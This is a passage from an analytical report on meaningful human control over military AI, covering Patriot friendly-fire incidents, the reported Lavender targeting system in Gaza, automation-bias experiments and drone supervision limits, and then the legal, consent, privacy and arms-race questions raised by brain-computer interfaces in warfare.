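An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and he has a good case. The officer had a way to prevent the launch, but he either did not know or had forgotten how it worked.

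The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the missiles caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Because enemy missiles were so rare by comparison, false alarms are as much of a problem here as in brain monitoring. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

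### Target recommendations in Gaza

The dispute over Israel's use of AI in Gaza is mainly about time and information. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 for how closely they matched the characteristics of militants. According to Fortune (2024), the magazine's sources said that the resulting list at one point held as many as 37,000 people, and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. The sources were anonymous intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

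In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer described the reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to confirm that it was a man. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a recommendation. According to The Conversation, an Israeli source had earlier told Middle East Eye that it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target.

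The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted in The Washington Times (April 2024), it denied using AI that "identifies terrorist operatives" and described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". It said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. In a reply to the Guardian quoted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

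The two accounts are partly compatible. Officers under pressure can treat software's output as a target list even if the software is officially a database, and an order to verify targets does not show how long anyone spent verifying them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets would explain such hurried reviews.

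If the officers' account is accurate, the review met neither the time nor the information condition. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, at 20 seconds each, and about 770 shifts at ten minutes each. If 90 per cent accuracy means that one name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that a target is male would remove the women among them but not the civilian men. An officer could stop an attack by declining to approve it, but a 20-second check provided hardly any grounds for doing so.

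Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports that people made decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any individual review. People controlled that decision, but their control would not make a low standard of evidence any safer for civilians.

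### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The largest military-themed test is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, who asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. It worked as follows:

1. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by a few visible features and practised five times without a time limit.
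2. In each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, described as well tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.
4. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people more willing to follow its advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

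Switching is an imperfect measure of bias because it is the right response to good advice. Participants also found the task hard. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from almost anyone.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer.

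| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row adjusts for differences such as practice scores, sex and background in AI, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain their whole advantage. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. This suggests that the cadets paid attention to the quality of the advice.

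Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from a machine, but the figures probably overstate it. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and should have received AI advice in four out of nine, or about 524. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it.

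The cadets' result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. The cadets had chosen a military career and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Nobody was tired or in danger. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, a safeguard that an officer working from a target list lacks. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often officers would approve a bad recommendation.

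### When adding a person helps

Ideally, a person and a machine together would make better decisions than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, nearly all on civilian tasks such as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

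The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
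| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who know birds can probably tell when the AI is wrong about one, but people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews cannot tell when to overrule it. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, which date from 2020 to 2023, so there are probably now more tasks on which people cannot tell when to overrule it.

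This weakens the case for treating human approval as a safeguard in itself. Armed forces may still have reason to keep the person, because average accuracy counts every mistake equally. A commander may accept more missed targets to avoid one attack on a school, and may want someone to be accountable for the decision. But the reviewer needs information the software lacks, such as a report that a family has moved into the building.

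### How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

Attention is the scarcest resource for a pilot directing uncrewed aircraft. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. It is based on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without help, and interaction time, which is how long the person must then spend on it.

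A drone that can be left for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention has a cycle of 50 seconds. It therefore takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so one person can handle five:

vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 40 / 10 + 1 = 5

An operator of five drones attends to one at a time while the other four fly autonomously. At that rate, a pilot with four such drones would spend 80 per cent of the time on them, leaving 20 per cent for flying the crewed aircraft.

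The formula works only if the drones take turns. In combat they may all find something at the same moment, for example when they fly over the same convoy. The pilot then has to deal with them one by one, and the last drone waits while the pilot handles the other three. Deciding on an attack is also likely to take longer than approving a new course. The table assumes that each drone can still be left for 40 seconds and flies at 250 metres a second:

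| Attention per decision | Drones the formula allows | Wait for the last of four | Distance it flies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 30 seconds | 7.5 km |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 1 minute | 15 km |
| 60 seconds | 1.7 | 3 minutes | 45 km |

If each decision takes as long as the Tornado's attackers had to make theirs, a pilot cannot properly supervise even two drones. The pilot's control then depends on what a drone does while it waits for an answer. If it circles until one comes, the pilot keeps control but may lose the target. If it attacks when nobody answers, the pilot controls only the decisions that happen to reach the pilot first.

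The simple formula can overestimate or underestimate how many robots one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich themselves note that each robot takes more attention as the number rises, because the operator has to remember what they are all doing. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested a new version and found that the two most common models overestimate the number. People also misjudge how long a robot can be left alone. If a pilot checks every 20 seconds on drones that could manage for 40, the formula gives three drones instead of five. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* describes calculations and simulations in which the largest workable team was always at least as large as fan-out predicts. Answering the robots' requests in a better order than first come, first served also let them survey an area much faster.

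These findings address different questions. A survey robot that waits for attention loses only time, so adding one can still increase the total work done, but an armed drone that waits may lose its target or come under fire. The research also covers robots in general rather than combat aircraft, so it gives no reliable number for an air force to adopt.

The other three conditions would depend on the aircraft's design. The pilot would have the authority to refuse an attack. But most of the pilot's information would come from the drone that had proposed the target, and jamming could cut the radio link needed to stop the drone.

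### Control before the mission

Some argue that people exercise control mainly in advance. Engineers, lawyers and commanders have months to test a weapon, restrict it to certain targets, areas and times, and write rules of engagement. No operator can do comparable work in a minute. US and British policy both accept limits set before launch as a form of human control. There may be no practical alternative against ballistic missiles. Hawley, one of Patriot's sharpest critics, agrees that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervised each shot too closely.

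The Tornado inquiry gives this side some support. The overly broad criteria, weak rules of engagement, missing codes and poorly planned air routes all predated the minute in which the crew had to decide. Tighter criteria might have saved the aircraft even if the crew had acted the same way.

People also make fatal mistakes without following a machine. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters on 1 March 2026 and that all six crew members survived. Air Data News cited early reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles. If so, a pilot made the same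 kind of error as the Patriot crews.

### Approval as a formality

The opposing side argues that human approval under time pressure adds little to what the machine has already decided. The title of *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence that covers the Patriot shootdowns, expresses this idea. It is now a political issue in the United States. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington.

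Patriot is also the best evidence for this side. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

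Armed forces also buy this software to save time and staff, which leaves less human attention for each target. Kahn and colleagues report that in exercises, 20 people in a US unit using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If the output was similar, each person was responsible for about 100 times as much.

Limits set in advance can also fail in situations nobody foresaw. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The people who wrote its criteria could not have known that a particular Tornado would lose its identification signal, but a well-informed crew might have recognised it as a friendly aircraft heading home.

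Control exercised in advance is probably adequate when the target is easy to define and mistakes are rare, as with ballistic missiles over an area without aircraft. It is much weaker when a target's status depends on context. Whether a man in Gaza belongs to an armed group may depend on facts that no sensor records, and no general rule can settle his case. Somebody has to examine the evidence in such cases, which takes longer than 20 seconds.

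### Evidence that would decide between them

The useful measure of human control is how many of the wrong recommendations reviewers catch. A high approval rate would not show that they approve recommendations without checking them, because if 99 per cent are correct, a careful officer should approve about 99 per cent.

Armed forces could test whether reviewers have meaningful control by planting false targets in exercises and giving reviewers 20 seconds, one minute or ten minutes for each. If officers caught most of the errors only when they had ten minutes, approval in 20 seconds would be a formality. The testers should also run the same exercise with no reviewer. If the preset limits kept errors just as low, people would be exercising control by setting those limits in advance. The exercises would have to include surprises, such as a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter, because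 preset limits look more effective when a test includes only the situations they were written for.

Records from real operations could then show whether officers behave the same way in war. They would need to include how long the officer spent on each recommendation, what evidence they opened, what they decided and what investigators later learned about the target. The Senate's draft defence bill would require records of how a system selected each target, but data on the officer's review matter just as much. Without such records, outsiders have to rely on anonymous testimony or official denials, as they do over Gaza.

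### Training, delays and displays

Training is a plausible remedy if it is long and realistic. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system and had them practise with cases like the two shootdowns. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, that it moved people on before they were proficient, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script. A short introductory course may also be risky. Horowitz and Kahn did not test one, but they found that people with a little AI background were the most likely to follow an AI's advice.

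Operators may find it harder to stay vigilant when a machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Planting occasional errors in exercises could help operators stay alert by giving them something to find.

Forced delays work when waiting does little harm. A short wait would probably have saved the Tornado, and an officer reviewing a name in a database can often wait an hour. An incoming ballistic missile leaves no time to wait. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force took over all Patriot launch decisions. Hawley says this in effect took the system out of the fight, because asking permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Units also need enough staff to make use of a forced delay. If the same officers must clear the same number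 of targets, a ten-minute rule will create a backlog and pressure to abolish the rule.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, despite the popularity of displaying uncertainty. A reviewer who sees "90 per cent" still has to work out whether this case is among the 10 per cent where the AI is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that make people verify the output independently. For target recommendations, this could mean showing the officer the raw intelligence and asking for a judgment before revealing the software's score.

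The most reliable remedy may be for the pilot to supervise fewer aircraft or to let only one at a time request permission to attack. The others would have to hold fire until the pilot was free, so the team would lose some of the speed it was built for.

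## What would a brain link change about legal responsibility and soldiers' rights?

A brain link would not free a soldier, a commander or a state from responsibility for an unlawful attack, but could make it much harder to establish what the soldier had decided. The most serious legal problem would arise if a weapon fired on a brain signal that comes before a conscious decision. Soldiers could also face pressure to accept a device and might have little say over who sees its recordings. There is no public evidence that any armed force fires weapons through a brain-computer interface, so the legal arguments concern hypothetical systems.

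### One death, four explanations

Suppose a soldier with an implant controls a ground robot that carries a machine gun. The robot's camera shows a man without a uniform firing a rifle near friendly troops. The decoder registers a command to fire, and software aims the gun and kills him. He turns out to be a herdsman who had just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, borrows the herdsman from the roboticist Noel Sharkey to show how much a soldier may need to know before firing lawfully. The same death could have at least four causes:

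| What happened | What the soldier intended | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder was right, but the soldier took the herdsman for a fighter | To attack a man believed to be a fighter | The soldier, if the mistake was careless |
| The decoder misread the soldier, who was still watching | Nothing yet | Those who tested and approved the device |
| The weapon fired on the brain's first response to the rifle | Nothing yet | Those who chose that design |
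| The soldier chose another man, and the software "corrected" the aim | To attack someone else | Those who designed and approved the software |

If the decoder read the soldier's intention correctly, the link hardly affects legal responsibility. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so the soldier's honest belief that the target was a fighter would normally be a defence, as it would be with a rifle. A national court could still punish negligence.

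Responsibility is harder to judge when a BCI misreads a soldier's brain signals. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) point out in *Cyborg Soldiers* that criminal law traditionally treats people as either in control of their actions or not, and a BCI could leave a soldier somewhere in between. The decoder's false alarms in the driving study showed that the risk of misreading is real.

In *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, Rathkopf (2025) argues that we can judge users morally without first settling whether the device read them correctly. Rathkopf would treat a BCI like any other complex tool. By that standard, a soldier who connects a decoder to a loaded gun near civilians, knowing that the decoder sometimes triggers by mistake, is to blame for taking the risk. This accounts well for recklessness but helps less with a charge of deliberately attacking civilians, because the court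 would then have to know whether the soldier chose to fire.

### Does an early brain signal count as a decision?

Koecke compares two ways of firing the robot's gun. With an active BCI, the soldier fires by imagining pressing a button with the right hand. With a reactive BCI, the soldier watches a series of images, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and the gun fires when the system detects the brain's response to a target. That response comes about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, before the soldier is aware of it. The soldier can switch the system off at any time but cannot stop a shot that the response has already triggered.

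Such a response is not a decision to attack. A soldier may recognise an enemy fighter but hold fire because a child is standing next to him, and the signal shows only the recognition. The recognition is also unreliable. Koecke cites a 2017 US Army experiment in which participants had to pick out people carrying guns and spare unarmed people. Median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 per cent, depending on the set-up. At two images a second, that would mean about 6 to 14 mistakes a minute. Even a correct response in such a test would have picked out the herdsman, because he was carrying a gun.

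The two designs overlap more than they seem to, as Koecke concedes. The Australian soldier with the robot dog also relied on a response that the display evoked in his brain, but he chose which flickering square to concentrate on. Conversely, an active BCI tuned to react as early as possible could fire while the soldier was still preparing to press the imaginary button, because the brain's movement rhythm changes before the movement itself.

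A better legal test would be whether the soldier has time to cancel after becoming aware of the command. Engineers could provide that time by making the weapon wait for a deliberate second signal, but the weapon would then lose most of the speed that made the reactive design attractive.

### What commanders, developers and states answer for

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of their troops' crimes if they "should have known" about them and failed to act. Lubell and Al-Khateeb argue that a live stream of data from soldiers' brains would increase what commanders can be expected to know. Such data might help commanders prevent a crime, but it would also make it harder for them to argue that they didn't know about one.

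An exhausted soldier's honest mistake about the herdsman is not a war crime, so an ignored fatigue alert would matter more in a negligence case. A single alert would also be weak evidence, because fatigue monitors may give more false alarms than correct ones. But if a commander had seen repeated warnings of extreme stress in a soldier who had already threatened prisoners, and left that soldier on guard, the commander would find it hard to claim that later abuse was unforeseeable.

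Lubell and Al-Khateeb think that if commanders could also stimulate soldiers' brains or trigger the release of hormones, doing so might amount to giving a direct order. That would increase the commander's responsibility and might reduce the soldier's.

Developers are harder to hold legally responsible. A programming error is not a war crime, although hiding test results that showed the gun misfiring could be a crime under national law. The herdsman's family would also struggle to sue the manufacturer in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors that follow reasonably precise government specifications and warn the government of dangers they know about.

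The state's position is clearer. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a state that has joined it responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. If the attack broke the laws of war, the state may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Enemy interference could shift some of the blame, but not if the armed force had knowingly fielded a vulnerable device.

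Lawyers disagree about how well existing law would handle brain links. Lloyd and Lambert, in *Neurotechnology & the law*, see "profound gaps" in the rules on war and responsibility. Lubell and Al-Khateeb are more confident that the law can adapt, though they expect finding the answers to take work. The herdsman's case supports their view on the state's duties. The law falls short mainly in punishing individuals, because each person involved may have made only a small mistake.

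### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Each state carries out its own review and does not have to publish it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A BCI that only monitors a soldier's health would not need such a review. Lubell and Al-Khateeb think one might be necessary if the same device could also stimulate the brain or feed information into targeting. Reviewers would then have to examine how the device influences the soldier as well as whether it works.

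Koecke applies Article 36 to both designs. The active BCI passes because the soldier can hesitate, look again and weigh the harm to civilians. The reactive BCI fails, for these reasons:

1. A lawful attacker has to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. The reactive BCI fires before the soldier can consciously do either.
2. Tests could compare the soldier's automatic responses with the same soldier's later judgment. Even if the two usually matched, the tests could not guarantee a lawful response in every new situation.
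3. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and a safer alternative exists, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously.
4. The need for speed does not justify giving up that alternative. A ban would slow both sides equally, and an armed force cannot use the pace of combat as an excuse if its own choice of weapons created that pace.

The last step is the weakest, because an enemy might ignore the ban. Koecke also writes that the brain spots a target "much faster than any computer could", which is no longer true. Image-recognition software can process a picture in a few hundredths of a second. This strengthens the case against the reactive BCI, since an armed force that cared only about speed would use software without the brain.

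Some lawyers would narrow the review. According to Koecke, William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, opposes including the rule against excessive civilian harm, because whether harm is excessive depends on the particular attack. The reactive BCI would still have to distinguish fighters from civilians. Boothby's *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* (2026) examines how existing law applies to thought-controlled weapons, direct brain-to-brain communication, and devices for use against an enemy's brain. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, has published a series of posts on the book. EuropeSays' *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare Series* (2026) republished the post on human rights law, titled "Still Human?", on 1 December.

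### Could a soldier count as a weapon?

Maxwell Mehlman, Patrick Lin and Keith Abney proposed in 2013 that lawyers treat all soldiers as weapons, enhanced or not. This would avoid having to decide how much enhancement turns a person into a weapon. Critics, including Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner in *Soldier 2.0* (2016), rejected the idea, and Koecke agrees that it would reduce a person to an instrument. Sharp (2022) argues more narrowly that a person merged with a sufficiently advanced BCI could be powerful enough to be classified as a weapon.

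Koecke takes a middle position, arguing that the soldier is part of a weapon system, and therefore a "means of warfare", but is not a weapon, because a weapon cannot decide to stop. The soldier also remains a combatant with all the usual protections. Koecke's main argument is that a captured BCI weapon does not work without its operator's brain, whereas anyone can fire a captured rifle.

The same argument would apply to a pistol that unlocks only for its owner's fingerprint. That pistol is also useless to a captor, but nobody would call the owner part of it. The argument also doesn't hold for every device, since another soldier could put on a captured EEG headset and train a new decoder.

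Differing national definitions make the dispute harder to settle. According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans*, the US definition of "means" includes the personnel a weapon needs, while Britain treats "means" and "weapons" as similar terms. The two allies could therefore review the same headset differently. Reviewers can still test the soldier and the device together without calling the soldier a weapon, much as test pilots help to assess a cockpit.

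The label would matter most after capture. An enemy may not attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, but a soldier cannot put down an implant. Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that it might keep transmitting what a wounded prisoner sees and hears, or let someone pretend to surrender while calling in a strike. Captors who feared this might stop accepting surrenders. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest an off switch that the soldier controls, a duty to declare the implant, and a way for captors to check that it has stopped transmitting. *A cyborg soldier is a soldier like any other* reaches a similar conclusion about a "telepath pilot", who would still be entitled to protection once out of the fight, though it would be difficult to identify such a soldier.

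### Closer to intent, or no time to reconsider?

Supporters hope a brain link would make a weapon follow a person's intentions more closely. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a best case in which AI and a two-way BCI make a soldier more aware of the surroundings and so help protect civilians. Opponents fear the link would remove the pause in which a soldier might have second thoughts.

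A brain link that waits for a deliberate command would leave the soldier as much time to identify the herdsman as a trigger would. The danger is that designers or commanders could use the faster link as a reason to shorten that time.

Information sent into the brain raises a different problem. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine an AI system that notices a threat in a soldier's field of view and signals it directly to the brain, like a comrade shouting "enemy to your left". A soldier can doubt a comrade's warning, but may be unable to doubt a signal that feels like their own perception. The soldier would then be in the loop while carrying out the machine's judgment. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, similarly worries that such devices could weaken users' autonomy. No existing device can send such a detailed message, so the risk is not a current one, but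 it is a reason to set limits early.

Brain signals could also stop a weapon from firing, if it were built to detect the error response that the Australian researchers used with their robot. A false alarm would then block a shot the soldier meant to take. That could endanger the soldier, but it would not kill a herdsman.

Marina Favaro and Elke Schwarz examined the same tension in nuclear decisions in an article for the Arms Control Association. *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, a summary by the German peace research institute IFSH, lists their three scenarios, in which a brain interface might affect leaders and their advisers, the people who carry out a launch order, or the phase before a decision.

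The potential gain looks small. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and an American president might have only a few minutes to decide on a response. Sending the order half a second sooner would hardly help. Getting warnings to the president faster might save more time, but it would also speed up false warnings, like the one Stanislav Petrov needed time to doubt in 1983.

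HSToday's *Neurowarfare’s Threat to Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* quotes a 2025 US Strategic Command statement that AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making" in nuclear command. The statement is about AI and does not show that anyone plans to use a BCI for that purpose. HSToday warns that new connected devices would give attackers more opportunities to interfere.

### Consent and refusal

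A soldier's consent means less when the person asking for it also decides the soldier's next posting. Under the US Air Force's consent form for dextroamphetamine, taking the stimulant was voluntary, but a commander could ground a pilot who declined. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot who had taken it bombed Canadian troops training in Afghanistan and killed four of them. His lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired his judgment. The Air Force, which had supplied the drug, still found him guilty of dereliction of duty.

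For some drugs, US law lets the president waive soldiers' consent. During the Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the Pentagon give troops products against nerve agents and botulism without their consent, although the agency had not approved the products for those uses. In 1998 Congress reserved this decision for the president. Under section 1107 of Title 10 of the US Code, the president must now determine in writing that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security. The waiver applies only to a particular military operation, and the armed forces must still tell troops that the drug is unapproved and describe its possible side effects.

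The section covers drugs, so it would not allow a president to impose a brain implant. It could apply to an unapproved version of the light-activated stimulant that DARPA wants from its AWARE program.

Once the FDA has approved a product, soldiers have much weaker grounds to refuse it. In 2003 a federal judge halted compulsory anthrax vaccination because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for use against inhaled anthrax. After the FDA did so, the Pentagon made it compulsory again for some troops. The armed forces later discharged more than 8,000 people for refusing the Covid-19 vaccine. Brain surgery on a healthy person is far more invasive than an injection, so a court might well treat an order to undergo it differently. A headset is a more likely test case, because it leaves no wound and a commander could present it as ordinary equipment.

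### Leaving the service with an implant

A soldier leaving the service can hand back a headset, but removing an implant takes another operation. Some veterans might prefer to keep their implants, while the armed forces might want a secret device back. Lubell and Al-Khateeb note that even a removable device could leave changes in the brain that are hard to reverse.

The US company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving civilian patients with no reliable source of repairs. A veteran with a military implant would similarly depend on the government for support. In the United States, a dishonourable discharge generally bars a veteran from government health care, so a soldier punished by a court-martial might lose access to the only doctors who understood the device. Armed forces could prevent this by promising, before surgery, to provide lifelong care whatever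 the terms of discharge.

### Who may see a soldier's brain data?

Some scientists quoted in *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) fear that AI's ability to monitor soldiers' mental states will improve faster than protections against misuse of the data. US privacy rules already let doctors give commanders the medical information needed to judge a soldier's fitness for duty. The Air Force's project with Neurable would go further by also recording troops off duty. A reading that helps a medic spot a brain injury could also hurt the soldier's chances of promotion.

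In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states treat neural data as highly sensitive and ban its compulsory use in the administration of justice, including for lie detection, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). People would have to give explicit consent and could withdraw it. The recommendations do not bind governments, and they cover justice systems rather than military service. They would matter to the soldier in the herdsman's case if a prosecutor demanded the implant's recordings.

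The soldier might want those recordings even more than the prosecutor does, because they could be the only proof that the decoder had misread a signal. Deleting them all to protect privacy would destroy that evidence. An armed force could instead record the decoder's input and output only while the weapon is live, and have investigators outside the soldier's chain of command keep the log.

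## Is there a neurotechnology arms race, and what could restrain it?

There is no good public evidence of a neurotechnology arms race. The United States and China both pay for research on brain interfaces, and officials in several countries cite rivals to justify such work, but nothing public shows one armed force building up the capability in response to another. The evidence of a race in human-machine teaming is much stronger. Existing agreements barely address changing soldiers' brains, and compliance with a ban on enhancing them would be very hard to verify.

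### What counts as an arms race

In an arms race, rivals increase a military capability in response to each other. Two states can work on the same technology at the same time for other reasons, so parallel work alone does not show that they are in a race.

Commercial competition also gives governments a reason to fund neurotechnology. Hensing and Schlecht (2025), in *Action Potentials*, place neurotechnology within "intense global competition over technology leadership" and suggest that BCIs might become a platform comparable to smartphones. A government that believes this has good reason to subsidise BCI companies even if it has no military rival. China's industrial targets for 2027 and 2030 are consistent with that motive.

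Another explanation is parallel research, since scientists in different countries often take up a problem when the tools for it become available. The United States, China, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia all started large public brain projects within about a decade. Most of them are allies or partners, so mutual fear cannot explain the pattern. Parallel research would also explain CSET's finding that Chinese work on non-medical BCIs is about as sophisticated as American and British work.

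These categories can be hard to separate because the technology is dual-use. Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, contrasted neuroscience, where civilian research had outpaced the military's, with the internet, which began as a military project and spread to civilians. A defence ministry may therefore find a rival's hospital research threatening even if no soldier takes part in it.

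### The security dilemma in numbers

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. Mantellassi and Madziwa quote an expert view that governments increasingly think the best protection against weaponized neurotechnology is to develop it themselves. If two governments reason this way, each will see the other's defensive program as a threat.

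Suppose states A and B each decide whether to develop a military brain interface. If both hold back, each values the outcome at 3, because neither pays for the devices or fears the other's. If both develop one, each values the outcome at 1, because it has spent the money and is no safer. A state that holds back while the other develops one values the outcome at 0.

The result depends on what a state gains by developing alone. If the advantage is large, worth 4, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

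| Large advantage | B holds back | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A develops | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by developing and 3 by holding back. If B develops, A gets 1 by developing and 0 by holding back. A therefore develops in either case, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not solve this problem, because developing is better for A even if A is certain that B will hold back.

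Now suppose that developing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the device barely works:

| Small advantage | B holds back | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A develops | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. If B develops, A still has to develop. Either outcome can last, so each state's confidence in the other becomes decisive. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back:

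1. Holding back is worth 3p to A on average.
2. Developing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which equals 1 + p.
3. Holding back is the better choice if 3p is greater than 1 + p, so p has to be more than one half.

With a large advantage, developing would be worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p.

Real states choose again every year, which makes restraint somewhat easier. Even when the advantage is large, a state might decide against gaining 1 this year if its rival would then start developing too, leaving it 2 worse off in every later year. But that prospect deters a state only if it expects its rival to notice.

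The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive neurotechnology are hard to tell apart, because a headset that keeps a sentry awake could also keep a bomber crew awake.

On present evidence, the small-advantage table describes neurotechnology better. Healthy people still control machines better by hand than with any headset, and the effects of brain stimulation are small or inconsistent. But a government that expects a breakthrough will act as if the advantage were large.

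### Does neurotechnology meet the definition?

In an arms race, rival states should raise their military budgets in response to each other. Outsiders cannot check this for neurotechnology because neither the United States nor China publishes its total military spending on it. The civilian figures do not resemble a military build-up. In *Neurotechnology and international security*, Kosal and Putney (2023) found that the US BRAIN Initiative, a public research program launched in 2013, had awarded $1.9 billion in grants by 2021. Only about $21.2 million of that, or 1.1 per cent, went directly to brain-machine interfaces.

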